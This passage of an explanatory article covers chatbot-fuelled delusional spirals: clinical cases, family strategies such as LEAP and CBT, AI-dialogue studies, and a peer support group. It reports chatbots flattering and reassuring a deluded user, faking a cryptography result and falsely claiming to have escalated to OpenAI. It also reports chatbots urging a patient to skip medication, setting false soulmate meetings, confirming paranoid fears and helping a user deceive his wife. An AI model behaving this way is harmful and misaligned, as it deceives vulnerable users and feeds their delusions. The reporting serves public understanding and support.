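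*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which a chatbot directly interfered with treatment. A 19-year-old in a first-episode program barely improved after six weeks on medication. A peer support worker gained his trust and learned that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot named Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. With his agreement, the team switched him to a monthly injection. He and the team also wrote a plan under which he deleted his chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory, used it only for short supervised tasks and joined an in-person support group. Over about three months, he came to hold his delusions less firmly. Because the injection and the plan were introduced together, either could explain the change. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the account a "vignette,"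 so it may be partly illustrative.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who had not slept for seven days when her parents brought her to the hospital. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. No one had given her illegal drugs, but she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus. Doctors first looked for a physical illness and found none. Her mania cleared after three weeks of medication and intensive treatment at home. She became depressed about two months after the hospital visit and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, so taking away her phone would not have been enough.

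Anthony Tan, a technology founder, had spent months working with ChatGPT on a moral theory meant to save humanity from AI. Tan recalls in *Surviving AI Psychosis* that he had gone a few days without sleep when he took a cannabis edible to help him sleep. He had had a milder breakdown before. His roommate and a friend persuaded him to go to the hospital, and they called an ambulance together. He started sleeping again after fourteen days on the ward and went home within another week.

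Sleep loss appears in all of these cases except the 19-year-old's, and three also involve stimulants (a prescription stimulant, cocaine and energy drinks). Lack of sleep can help bring on mania, and mania keeps people awake, so it is often impossible to tell which came first. A chatbot available all night can make either one worse. Psychosis can also develop without drugs. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with paranoid delusions and insomnia who had no psychiatric history and did not misuse drugs.

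### When to get emergency help first

Some signs call for an ambulance or an emergency department before anyone discusses whether the beliefs are true:

- The person talks about suicide or about hurting someone, or seems likely to act on a belief in a dangerous way.
- The person has slept little or not at all for several days.
- The person has stopped eating or drinking, or can't stay safe without someone watching.

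A delusion can put someone in danger even if nothing they say sounds like a threat. The 19-year-old avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve the coded messages he thought he was receiving. Confusion and fever, which the 13-year-old had, are also urgent because a physical illness can cause symptoms that look psychiatric.

Emergency care sometimes involves force, but on different grounds from deprogramming. English law allowed doctors to detain Shah and Morrin's patient for up to 28 days because he lacked the capacity to consent and might have accidentally hurt himself or someone else. Believing in a spiritual awakening would not have been enough to detain him. The doctors lifted the detention as he improved. When he later refused his antipsychotic, the staff judged him capable of making that decision and stopped the drug.

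Relatives can save the doctors time by telling them when the person last slept properly and what he has taken, including prescribed stimulants, cannabis and energy drinks. They should also mention the chatbot, and bring the conversations if the person agrees. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask about AI use, but a busy emergency doctor may not think to ask.

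## Whether to argue with a deluded person

Even when nobody is in immediate danger, relatives have to decide what to say about the belief, and the advice they find seems contradictory. Exit counselors show cult members documents that undercut the group's claims, while clinicians who treat psychosis have long warned against contradicting a delusion. But in experiments published since 2024, chatbots have weakened many people's belief in a conspiracy theory in one conversation, mainly by giving them facts.

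None of this means you should flatly tell someone he is wrong. Exit counselors wait until the member agrees to talk, and the team that deprogrammed Ken gave him information for days but rarely disagreed with him outright. Many therapists discuss the evidence for a delusion once the patient trusts them. The disagreement is over whether evidence against a belief is what changes it, and how much trust has to come first.

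### Reactance and the urge to deny

Reactance, which may have made some abducted cult members more resistant, can affect anyone whose beliefs come under pressure. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people try to regain their freedom to think and act as they like when someone threatens it, often by holding on to what that person wants them to give up. A sound argument can therefore fail because the person hears it as an order.

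*Resist the negation reflex* (Arnold and Vakhrusheva, 2016) applies this to therapy. A therapist who hears a delusion may feel that it threatens his own belief in a stable reality, and automatically deny it to protect that belief. The denial provokes reactance, which makes the patient harder to reach and gives the therapist more to deny. Arnold and Vakhrusheva think the therapist has to break this loop, since the patient is unlikely to.

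A sister or husband probably feels the reflex to contradict a delusion more strongly than a therapist does. Arnold and Vakhrusheva start from the common clinical view that confrontation does harm, and try to explain it. Their argument therefore doesn't show how often contradicting a delusion hardens it, or by how much. Clinical experience could also mislead, because people contradict the most stubborn delusions the most.

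Avoiding the subject also has drawbacks. *Intent to Understand the Meaning of Psychotic Symptoms*, an article on conversations between patients and psychiatrists, cites research showing that patients want to talk about their symptoms, but psychiatrists hold back because they fear colluding with a delusion or making the patient defensive. Patients then have to make sense of frightening experiences alone. Someone who uses a chatbot can discuss those experiences with it instead.

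### Amador's LEAP method

The psychologist Xavier Amador has a brother with schizophrenia, and he told The Carlat Report that he learned from his own mistakes as a family member. He developed LEAP with Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, for people who don't understand that they are ill. The letters stand for four steps:

- **Listen.** The relative listens without judging and repeats back what she has heard, including the delusional parts.
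- **Empathize.** She responds to the feelings behind the belief and treats them as normal.
- **Agree.** She looks for things they both think. A mother and son may disagree about whether he is ill but agree that he needs more sleep and wants his job back.
- **Partner.** They work together on the goals they share.

Boston University's *LEAP for Pills in the Trash Transcription* (2023) comments on a demonstration in which a young woman talks to a man who has thrown away his medication. She repeats back what he has told her rather than telling him she is worried or reminding him what the hospital doctors said. She then says she would feel the same way in his place, which visibly surprises him, and they go on to agree about several things. He doesn't promise to take the pills, and the commentator claims only that she has laid a foundation for later conversations about them.

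"Agree" is the easiest step to misunderstand. In HelpGuide's *Helping Someone with Schizophrenia*, Amador writes that relatives must respect the person's point of view but don't have to agree that the experience is real. The aim is to find reasons the person might accept treatment "even though they are not sick." Insomnia was one such reason for the manic man Shah and Morrin treated.

Relatives can eventually give their own opinion. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Amador advised them to listen and empathize first, then ask, "Can I make a suggestion?" He told Psychwire that people become interested in what he has to say only after they feel heard, and that education about the illness doesn't have that effect. Exit counselors, who bring binders of documents, would disagree with him about education.

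Amador calls LEAP evidence-based, but there is little evidence that it weakens delusions. In 2009, he and two colleagues published a randomized trial of LEAP as a psychotherapy, which they had designed to improve motivation for change, insight and adherence to medication. The trial therefore bears more on whether patients accept treatment than on whether they give up a belief.

Studies of relatives have been small. *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* followed 14 family carers who took a nine-week video course. Four of the nine sessions taught skills, but these combined LEAP with exercises from another therapy, and the study had no comparison group. *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis* tested a related training that teaches relatives to draw out a person's own reasons for change. Of 31 caregivers, 94% completed at least three of the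 four sessions, and 84% said they would definitely recommend it. These figures show that families will take such a course and like it, but they don't measure what happened to the patients' beliefs.

### Testing a belief together

In cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for psychosis, the therapist treats a delusion as the patient's explanation for things that have happened to him. The two of them look at what happened, consider other explanations and test some of them.

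The psychologist Daniel Freeman works with people who have persecutory delusions, the false belief that others mean them harm. His patients need only acknowledge that they worry about others harming them, not that they have a delusion (Freeman, 2026, *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety*). The therapist asks what evidence they have and stays open to the possibility that they are partly or completely right.

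The therapist then introduces an alternative in four parts. First, she explains why the patient's fear makes sense, given the voices he hears and the panic he feels outdoors. Second, she points out what he loses because of it. Third, she suggests that he may be a little safer now than he was, perhaps safe enough to visit a local café. Finally, she describes what he could do again if that were true. From then on, she asks him at each session how strongly he believes the new idea.

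They also run experiments. Suppose a patient always hurries out of shops and thinks he would have been attacked if he had stayed. He and the therapist write down what he expects to happen if he stays for ten minutes. He goes in, skips some of his usual precautions, and afterward they compare the result with the prediction. Freeman warns that some patients have "blocking beliefs" that they use to explain away a good result, such as the idea that their persecutors have a long-term plan. The therapist tries to draw out these beliefs and discuss what the patient gains and loses by acting on them.

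Freeman sees no need to dispute the delusion directly. A new belief exists alongside it at first and may gradually outweigh it. Exit counseling focuses mainly on the group's claims, but both approaches rely on the person reaching his own conclusion.

Across trials, CBT has had a small effect on delusions. *Corrigendum* (Mehl, Werner and Lincoln, 2019), which corrects their earlier meta-analysis, reports an effect size of 0.27 at the end of therapy in 13 trials that compared CBT with usual care. After an average of 47 weeks, the effect size was 0.16, which was not statistically significant. CBT did no better than other psychological treatments at either point. *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect* (Laws, 2016) had pointed out errors in the original analysis. It also noted signs that some unfavorable trials were never published. Allowing for four of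 them nearly halved the 0.27.

### The Feeling Safe trial

Freeman's group tried to do better by treating the problems that keep a delusion going, such as worry, poor sleep and low self-confidence. In *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) recruited 130 patients in England who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60% conviction. Nearly all of them were taking antipsychotics. They were randomly assigned, 64 to the Feeling Safe program and 66 to befriending, in which a therapist chatted supportively about everyday topics without challenging anything. The same nine psychologists provided both treatments over six months.

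| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction after 6 months | 49% | 60% |
| Conviction below 50% after 6 months | 32 of 63 (51%) | 22 of 63 (35%) |
| Average conviction after 12 months | 50% | 59% |

At six months, adjusted conviction was 10.7 points lower in the Feeling Safe group than in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how many patients' conviction fell below 50%, or in conviction at 12 months. Feeling Safe patients also got about a third more time with their therapists, which could explain part of their advantage.

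Freeman and colleagues report an effect size of 0.86 for Feeling Safe and describe their effects as the largest yet seen for persistent delusions. They divided the difference between the groups by the spread of scores at the start, which was narrow because everyone had to be at least 60% convinced of their delusion to join. Dividing by the much wider spread at six months gives about 0.34, close to the 0.3 to 0.4 that *A life more ordinary*, a study of patients' experiences of the program, gives for older forms of CBT. Still, Feeling Safe did better than sessions with a friendly therapist, which earlier versions of CBT had failed to do by the end of treatment.

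Befriended patients' conviction in their delusions fell by 27 points without anyone arguing with them. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because people tend to join a trial when they are at their worst, and there was no group without a therapist to show how much. Still, the result should reassure relatives who feel they have to address the delusion in every conversation.

The patients also became more willing to consider that they were wrong. The Feeling Safe group's estimate of the chance that they were mistaken rose from 19% to 48%, while the befriending group's rose from 20% to 37%. Only one of the 64 Feeling Safe patients completed the module on reasoning. Most had worked on worry, sleep or confidence, then gone out to test whether they were safe. This is good evidence that a delusion can weaken without a debate about it, at least over six months with a skilled therapist.

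Some programs, such as Psychosis REACH, teach relatives skills based on CBT. *Evaluation of a hybrid asynchronous-synchronous delivery model for family intervention in psychosis* reports that caregivers in Psychosis REACH became less anxious and less critical of the person they cared for. Only about half provided data at follow-up, and the study compared caregivers' results before and after the training.

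### Chatbots that argue with conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked whether earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too generic. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo argued against their specific reasons over three rounds, and they rated their confidence again. A comparison group chatted with it about something unrelated. Among participants whose theories it argued against, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

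In 2026, the journal Science issued a warning about the study, which it had published. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released that September, still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so the main finding looks sound.

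Two follow-ups in 2025 extended this research. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the approach after an assassination attempt and found a smaller effect (0.38). When someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump two months later, participants who had talked to the chatbot were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new attempt.

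In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then removed features one at a time to find which ones produced the effect. The 1,290 participants in their first experiment began with an average belief of about 82.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
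| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the chatbot to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the chatbot to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. A second experiment with 903 people used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about something else. Building rapport made no detectable difference. When told only to inform, the chatbot dropped most of its friendly remarks and was just as persuasive.

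Announcing an intention to persuade, or calling the conversation a debate, had little effect, although a simple theory of reactance predicts that both would make people defensive. But the experiment could detect only large differences, of around 6 or 7 points. The participants were also paid volunteers arguing with a machine that had no power over them, whereas a deluded man arguing with his sister may worry that she will call a doctor.

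The average participant still believed the theory afterward, but less firmly. Of those who started above the midpoint, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment and 23% did in the second.

### How a delusion differs from a conspiracy belief

Conspiracy believers and deluded patients can hold their beliefs with similar conviction. The conspiracy believers started at about 82 out of 100, and the Feeling Safe patients at 87%. But a conspiracy theory concerns a secret plot in public affairs, and believers usually pick it up from other people. A delusion more often concerns the person himself, and he may be the only one who holds it. It can also draw on recurring experiences. Unlike someone who doubts the moon landing, a patient who hears threatening voices may feel that he gets new evidence every day.

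The facts available for a rebuttal also differ. A chatbot can draw on decades of published answers to claims that the moon landing was faked, but nobody has written a rebuttal of one man's private mission. Someone with a delusion can also believe a conspiracy theory, and telling the delusion from the conspiracy belief takes training. An expert interviewed in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* says this is part of what psychiatrists spend years learning.

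No published trial appears to have tested these fact-based conversations on people with delusions. *Just the Facts* excluded incoherent answers and beliefs that weren't conspiracy theories, which would have kept many of them out. For example, a man who wrote that he had made a great discovery would probably have been excluded before he talked to the chatbot. The CBT trials are the closest evidence, and they suggest slower and smaller changes that depend on much more than facts.

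### A brother who says he has broken encryption

Suppose a man tells his sister that he and a chatbot have broken modern encryption. They have worked on it every night for three weeks, and he wants to warn the banks. She knows nothing about cryptography.

She could tell him, "That's impossible. It's just telling you what you want to hear." He will probably defend the work, perhaps with pages of mathematics she can't follow, and may decide that only the chatbot understands him. The evidence that contradicting him would harden a delusion is weak, mainly clinical experience and the theory of reactance. When the chatbot in *Just the Facts* disagreed without offering facts, belief fell slightly, but those participants weren't known to be deluded. It is more likely that he would stop telling her about the work. She also can't back up the word "impossible," because researchers do sometimes find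 real flaws in encryption.

A cryptographer would be in a better position, because he could show exactly which step fails, but even that may not change the person's mind. David, whose friend Michael had sent him the broken code, told 404 Media that the two had discussed how to know whether ChatGPT was lying. Michael still believed in his discovery.

If someone agreed with a deluded person instead of arguing, he would enjoy the conversation more but would probably come away surer of his belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points, about as much as it fell when the chatbot argued against the theories. Participants also found the chatbot more collaborative when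 it argued for the theories. A correction immediately afterward brought belief below where it had started, but participants had held the strengthened belief for only minutes.

This is fairly strong evidence that arguing for a false belief strengthens it in ordinary people, but weaker evidence about the sister, who would be offering praise rather than invented facts. *The Dynamics of Delusion* analyzes chat logs and finds that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other's delusional statements fit better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. That is consistent with the worry about agreement but doesn't prove it. If the sister voices doubts later, she will also have to explain why she hid them.

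A third choice is to ask him a question they can answer together: "You've put weeks into this, and if it's right, a lot of people need to know. How could we find out whether it works?" This acknowledges his effort without saying the discovery is real. If he is interested, she can suggest that a friend encrypt a short message with ordinary software and keep the original. He then tries to recover the exact words. The chatbot's claim that it has read the message doesn't count as recovering them. Breaking into a real bank is not an acceptable test, because it could get him arrested.

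Before the test, they should agree on what each result would mean. He might say that a failure would mean the government had interfered. It is better for her to hear this beforehand, when she can ask what result would change his mind, than for him to think of it afterward. She has to be willing to change her mind too, because otherwise her question is only a more polite way of telling him he is wrong.

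The evidence for this approach comes from CBT, in which trained therapists usually need months to produce a modest effect. Nobody has tested whether a single question from a relative helps. The Feeling Safe patients also had something to gain from being wrong, because it meant they were safe. The brother would lose what he believes is a great discovery, and grandiose delusions like his were the most common kind in the King's College accounts. He may refuse to test his idea, or still believe it after it fails. Even so, a question gives him less to argue with than a denial would, and it doesn't require his sister to agree with something she thinks is false.

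If he won't discuss a test, she can ask how he has been sleeping. He may be willing to answer, and since he has been working at night for three weeks, his sleep could matter more than the encryption.

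## How Allan Brooks and other users came to doubt their chatbots

Allan Brooks believed almost exactly what the imaginary brother did. In May 2025, he was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, a divorced father of three with no history of mental illness. Over 21 days, he spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT and came to think that he and the chatbot had invented mathematics that could break the world's encryption. The New York Times' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* draws on his complete chat history, in which he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, so his story depends less on memory than the others do.

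### Twenty-one days with "Lawrence"

After his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number simply. He already used the chatbot for recipes and for advice about his divorce. The conversation moved on to physics. When he said that current ways of modeling the world seemed too two-dimensional, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought the chatbot's tone changed from accurate to flattering at this point.

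Brooks had doubts on the first night. Around midnight, eight hours after his first question, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It told Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed famous people without degrees. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in the three weeks, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

Five days in, Brooks named ChatGPT "Lawrence." Their theory held that numbers "emerge" over time, and ChatGPT said the theory could help with cryptography. Brooks wanted proof. ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack standard encryption, but when they made little progress, it faked a success. Brooks had friends to talk to during his spiral, but neither he nor they knew enough to check the mathematics or notice the fake. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, told him he might be onto something and later admitted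 to feeling a little jealous.

Brooks thought that if the encryption was broken, someone had to warn the people who relied on it. He sent messages that ChatGPT had drafted to security professionals and to agencies including the National Security Agency. He also phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down what he said. One person, a mathematician at an American federal agency, replied and asked for proof.

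At first, the lack of other replies made the delusion worse. ChatGPT told Brooks that people weren't answering because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He texted Louis to forget everything he had said. But according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the continued silence began to make him less certain. When he asked ChatGPT whether the whole thing might have been a hallucination, it answered, "The work is sound."

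Brooks then described the discovery to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)." Brooks took this answer back to ChatGPT and, after a few tries, got it to admit that none of the discovery was real, according to Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read all the chats and found that ChatGPT had also falsely told Brooks it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

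Brooks was devastated and had suicidal thoughts. He told OpenAI what had happened, looked for similar cases on Reddit and began seeing a therapist that July.

It isn't clear how ill Brooks had been. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features," and noted that he had been eating and sleeping too little and using more cannabis. His therapist thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. If the psychiatrist is right, the episode may already have been easing when Brooks consulted Gemini, in which case the second opinion deserves less credit for changing his mind.

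### Why the second opinion worked

The New York Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude short excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and asked each to write the next reply. Wherever they joined the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini wasn't simply a more skeptical chatbot. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both chatbots confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

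Gemini probably helped Brooks because he gave it the whole claim at once, whereas ChatGPT had built the story with him over thousands of messages, each only slightly stranger than the last. The newspaper's test was small and used 2025 models, but it suggests that someone who wants a second opinion from a chatbot should describe the claim in a few plain sentences and leave out the transcript. Opening a new chat with the same chatbot may not be enough because, as Toner pointed out, ChatGPT's memory can carry over earlier conversations.

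Brooks also chose to make this check himself, when he wanted an answer and nobody was trying to change his mind. We can't tell from one case whether Gemini's reply would have had the same effect in the first week, or if a worried relative had sent it to him.

### Predictions that failed

Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in southern California, used ChatGPT to work on her scripts. In the spring of 2025, it told her it had been with her through many lifetimes. She already believed in past lives but thought this claim was crazy, and she says she never asked it to role-play. Soon she was talking to it at least ten hours a day. It called itself Solara and promised she would meet her soulmate on April 27, just before sunset, at a bench in a nature preserve. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes what happened next.

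Small visited the spot beforehand and couldn't find a bench. ChatGPT said it had got the location slightly wrong and sent her to a beach a mile away. On the evening itself, she dressed up and waited until half an hour after sunset, but nobody came. Back in her car, she asked what had happened. ChatGPT stopped using the Solara voice and apologized for leading her to believe that something would happen in real life.

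Soon after that apology, ChatGPT went back to being Solara and said Small's soulmate hadn't been ready. She stayed in the spiral for almost another month. The chatbot then set a second meeting, at a Los Angeles bookstore on May 24 at 3:14 p.m. "That was the moment that my spiral ended," she said of the wait there, in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. She confronted ChatGPT, which admitted it had misled her twice. She then reread her conversations to work out how it had happened and talked to her therapist. After seeing news reports that summer, she got in touch with others with the same experience. She still uses chatbots, but forces them into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

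Both meetings had a date, a time and a place, so both failures were hard to miss. The second may have been harder to excuse because the first had already been excused. Small also had to make the trip and wait, which an argument about past lives would never have required. Similarly, some of the people Wright interviewed had left their religious groups when a promised change didn't come.

A failed prediction often doesn't end a delusion by itself. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, told the BBC that the chatbot Grok had warned him in August 2025 that people were coming to kill him. At three in the morning, he went outside with a hammer to meet them and found an empty street. He didn't begin to emerge from the delusion until weeks later. The empty street was weak evidence against a plot, because the killers could still come another night. Freeman's "blocking beliefs"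 protect a delusion in the same way, but Hourican also had a chatbot that could supply them at any hour.

### Recognizing someone else's story

Hourican eventually came out of the delusion after reading news stories about people with similar experiences. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, had a similar but more sudden realization. He had asked ChatGPT for parenting advice, and the conversation turned to his own childhood trauma. ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy by sharing his experiences, and that he had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent six months building a free therapy chatbot, often working from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. and talking to ChatGPT through a headset.

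One user's chatbot failed whenever he tested it. The failures did not end his belief, but they left him wondering, "Why would the AI lie to me?" When he asked ChatGPT whether the work was real, it always said yes. Then he saw a television segment about Brooks, whose story answered his question. "It's claiming very similar things… what are the odds?" he recalled thinking (Harrison Dupré, *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*). He wrote to Brooks, who added him to an online support group.

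James, the man in upstate New York who wanted to rescue his chatbot, seems to have had no such doubts. He works in technology and had spent nine weeks on the project and at least $900 on a computer for his basement. The chatbot helped him hide the purpose from his wife, and he told her he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. He was still committed to the rescue when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks. About halfway through the article, he realized the same thing had happened to him. He texted it to friends, who replied with sympathy. He then looked for a therapist and contacted the support group.

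Nicholls and James recognized how the chatbot had treated Brooks, even though his discovery was about mathematics, while Nicholls was working on empathy and James on a captive mind. ChatGPT had told Nicholls that he was "uniquely qualified" to make his discovery, a claim that is harder to believe after learning that a stranger in Toronto heard much the same thing. An article also puts less pressure on readers than a relative does, because it is about someone else and they can stop reading. Hassan similarly described other groups' phobias to cult members before asking about their own.

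But many people who hear Brooks's story are unmoved by it. He told Harrison Dupré that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets one from a person who insists that he was never delusional and had really discovered something. It may also matter who the reader shows the story to. James sent it to his friends, while the user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* showed similar material to the chatbot, which dismissed it.

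### Coming out in hospital

For some people, doubt came only after treatment. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, stopped sleeping after weeks of long conversations with Grok and thought he was having a fatal brain hemorrhage. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that his family took him to several emergency departments, and each sent him home. His relatives encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Jim suspected the chatbot was to blame but couldn't make himself understood. In April 2025, he damaged a neighbor's property and called the police to force someone to assess him. Doctors then detained him in a psychiatric hospital.

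He still had his devices there and went on messaging Grok. Some months later, when he had already recovered, he came across an article about the support group that helped him understand the episode, and he spoke to the group's founder, Etienne Brisson. He told his mental health worker what he had learned, and the worker agreed that it fit his case.

Brisson's uncle also kept talking to his chatbot in a psychiatric hospital, where it wrote to him, "I will never leave you," according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. He now understands that the chatbot wasn't conscious, though Brisson thinks part of him still wishes it had been. A complete break from the chatbot can't explain either man's recovery. Hospitals also provide regular sleep, time and usually medication, and these accounts don't separate their effects.

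Quitting the chatbot may also not be enough on its own. A neurologist in Japan, whom the BBC calls Taka, believed that he had a bomb in his backpack and says ChatGPT confirmed it. Police searched the bag and found nothing. Taka then stopped using ChatGPT because he felt it was controlling his mind. He had lost trust in the chatbot, but for a delusional reason, and his condition got worse. He attacked his wife and tried to rape her. She escaped and called the police. He spent two months in hospital and has recovered, though she remains a little afraid of him.

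### Who tells these stories

Reporters mostly interview people who have recovered. Someone who still believes in his discovery has no reason to describe it as a delusion, and some people can no longer speak for themselves, such as a participant in the Stanford study of chat logs who died by suicide. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected are less limited in this way, because relatives, partners and others wrote nearly half of them and could describe someone who still believed.

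The press accounts also draw on the same support group. Brooks, Small, Nicholls and James all became moderators of it, and all five people CBS News interviewed were members. This probably makes reading a news story seem like a more common way out of a delusion than it is. The article James read mentioned the group, so readers who recognized themselves in the article also learned where to find others like them, and reporters could later find those readers there. Reporters would be much less likely to find someone who quietly lost interest in his theory or whose sister talked him out of it. Brooks is also suing OpenAI, which gives him a reason to emphasize the chatbot's role.

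People who look back on a confused few months may also settle on one decisive scene, such as the bookstore, and forget the smaller doubts that came before it. In Brooks's case, the transcript contains dozens of them.

Academic interviews have not yet solved these problems. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) began recruiting participants in November 2025 from an online community of people who had been through spirals, and interviewed each one for 60 to 90 minutes. They had interviewed 15 people by April 8, 2026, but their published findings cover only the first nine. The themes include grand theories, romantic attachment, belief that the AI was conscious and seeing oneself as a savior. Participants also described rejecting the concerns of relatives and others around them, which fits the press accounts,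 where family arguments were almost never a turning point.

The study's poster mentions "the break," apparently the end of a spiral, but not what usually caused it. One participant said, "I was just wrong." Another began doing things unrelated to technology. Others kept using chatbots, including one who tried to get the chatbot to help analyze the spiral and one who refused to give up chatbots because they were too useful for work. To compare these routes, a study would have to find people during a spiral and follow them, including those who never come to doubt their chatbots.

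### A wife who still believes

One of the support group's founders, who goes by Dex, joined because of his wife. In the spring of 2025, she began speaking and writing in what seemed to him a foreign language, and he discovered that she thought she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. The couple, who had been together for more than ten years and have two young children, are now divorcing. The published accounts come only from Dex, so they don't include her view of the marriage or the spirits.

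Brooks and Brisson say the group has had the most success with people who already have some doubts. Brooks also finds spiritual delusions much harder to dispute than scientific ones, because religion is already a matter of personal belief. Small's beliefs were spiritual too, but ChatGPT had promised her a particular person at a particular time. Dex describes no similar promise to his wife that could visibly fail. He told Harrison Dupré that he still wondered what would "pierce" her belief. By August 2026, he no longer hoped that talking to others in the group would show him how to reconnect with her.

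## The Spiral Support Group and recovery after leaving

Dex was one of the first four members of the Spiral Support Group, which is open to people who have been through a delusional spiral and to relatives like him. The group grew out of messages Etienne Brisson sent on Reddit in 2025 while looking for cases like his uncle's. He wrote to about 25 people in the first week, and around ten replied. He told NPR that their stories included six deaths or hospitalizations. The Human Line Project, which Brisson founded, now runs the group on Discord, a platform for text chat and calls.

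The group had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 by late that year, according to Harrison Dupré. In 2026, CBS News reported more than 300 and The Hustle about 400. These totals are a poor measure of how many people the group has helped, since they include relatives and a few clinicians and researchers. About 20 people attend the video meetings each week, according to The Hustle, so most members either take part in writing or hardly at all.

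### What each rule is for

The group was easy to join at first. Several people joined while still in crisis and posted long texts about their delusions, often written by a chatbot, or argued with other members that their discoveries were real. The Hustle also mentions trolling by defenders of AI. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before giving them access.

Newcomers then write an introduction saying who they are and why they came. They can read everyone else's, and moderators find that people quickly see how much their stories have in common. Some just read for days without posting, or join a call with the camera and microphone off. Chad Nicholls and James had a similar realization from a single news report. Dozens of introductions should be harder to dismiss than one article, because a reader can see chatbots giving the same praise to people with quite different theories.

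Users and relatives have separate channels because they often need different things. People who have just left a spiral like to go over it in detail, including what the chatbot promised and what its special words meant. Hearing this can be very painful for a woman whose husband is absorbed in the same kind of belief. Dex told NPR that the hardest situation is when someone recently out of a spiral "still speaks in reverence" about their chatbot. Going over a delusion at length might also prolong it for the person talking, but nobody has tested this.

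The two groups are only partly separated. Most channels are open to everyone, and one weekly video call includes both. James said that hearing from relatives shows him where a spiral leads "if I don't stop now." Relatives learn how good the spiral felt to the person in it, which they don't always want to hear. Dex wondered whether his wife had felt important and listened to in her spiral because he had failed to make her feel that way.

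Brooks described people who join "half in it," go back to the chatbot and return three, seven or ten days later. Relapse is common enough that when someone drops out, the moderators routinely all write to say that person is welcome back. The Discord server also has members online day and night, so someone tempted to open ChatGPT at 3 a.m. can write to a person instead. The Hustle describes this as mimicking the way people use AI, but James values that people in the group, unlike a chatbot, disagree with him and don't always answer right away.

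Members also post pictures of their pets and meals, remind one another to go to the gym, and meet weekly to make art. The moderators want people to have company and something to do other than talk to a chatbot.

The group sometimes keeps relatives company during a crisis, as a friend would. Harrison Dupré describes a retired woman who flew to her son's house because he was using methamphetamine and talking constantly to ChatGPT, which fed his paranoia. On some nights, Dex texted with her while she sat at the top of the stairs and her son screamed in the basement. She was also texting suicide hotlines. Her son needed medical help that no peer group could provide, and the moderators are clear that they don't offer therapy.

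### Impressions and the missing outcome data

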